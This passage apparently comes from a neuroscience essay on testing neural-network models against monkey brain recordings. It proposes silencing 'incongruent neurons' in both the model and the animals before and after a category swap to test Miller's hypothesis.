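Such experiments are difficult because a layer usually has more units than the neurons researchers have recorded, so many different changes in the model would correspond to the same change in the brain. Some of these would put the model into states it never normally enters and produce misleading results like those Grant and colleagues found in steering experiments. A failed prediction could therefore mean that the map is wrong rather than the model. Silencing a whole brain area and the matching part of the model would avoid some of this difficulty but would test less.

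The incongruent neurons are a good candidate because the model already gives a definite prediction about them. Researchers could silence them in the model and in monkeys, both before and after swapping the categories. If Miller's hypothesis is right, the model and the monkeys should both make fewer mistakes before the swap but take longer to adjust after it. If only the model changed this way, it would have correctly predicted that monkeys have such neurons but incorrectly predicted what they do.
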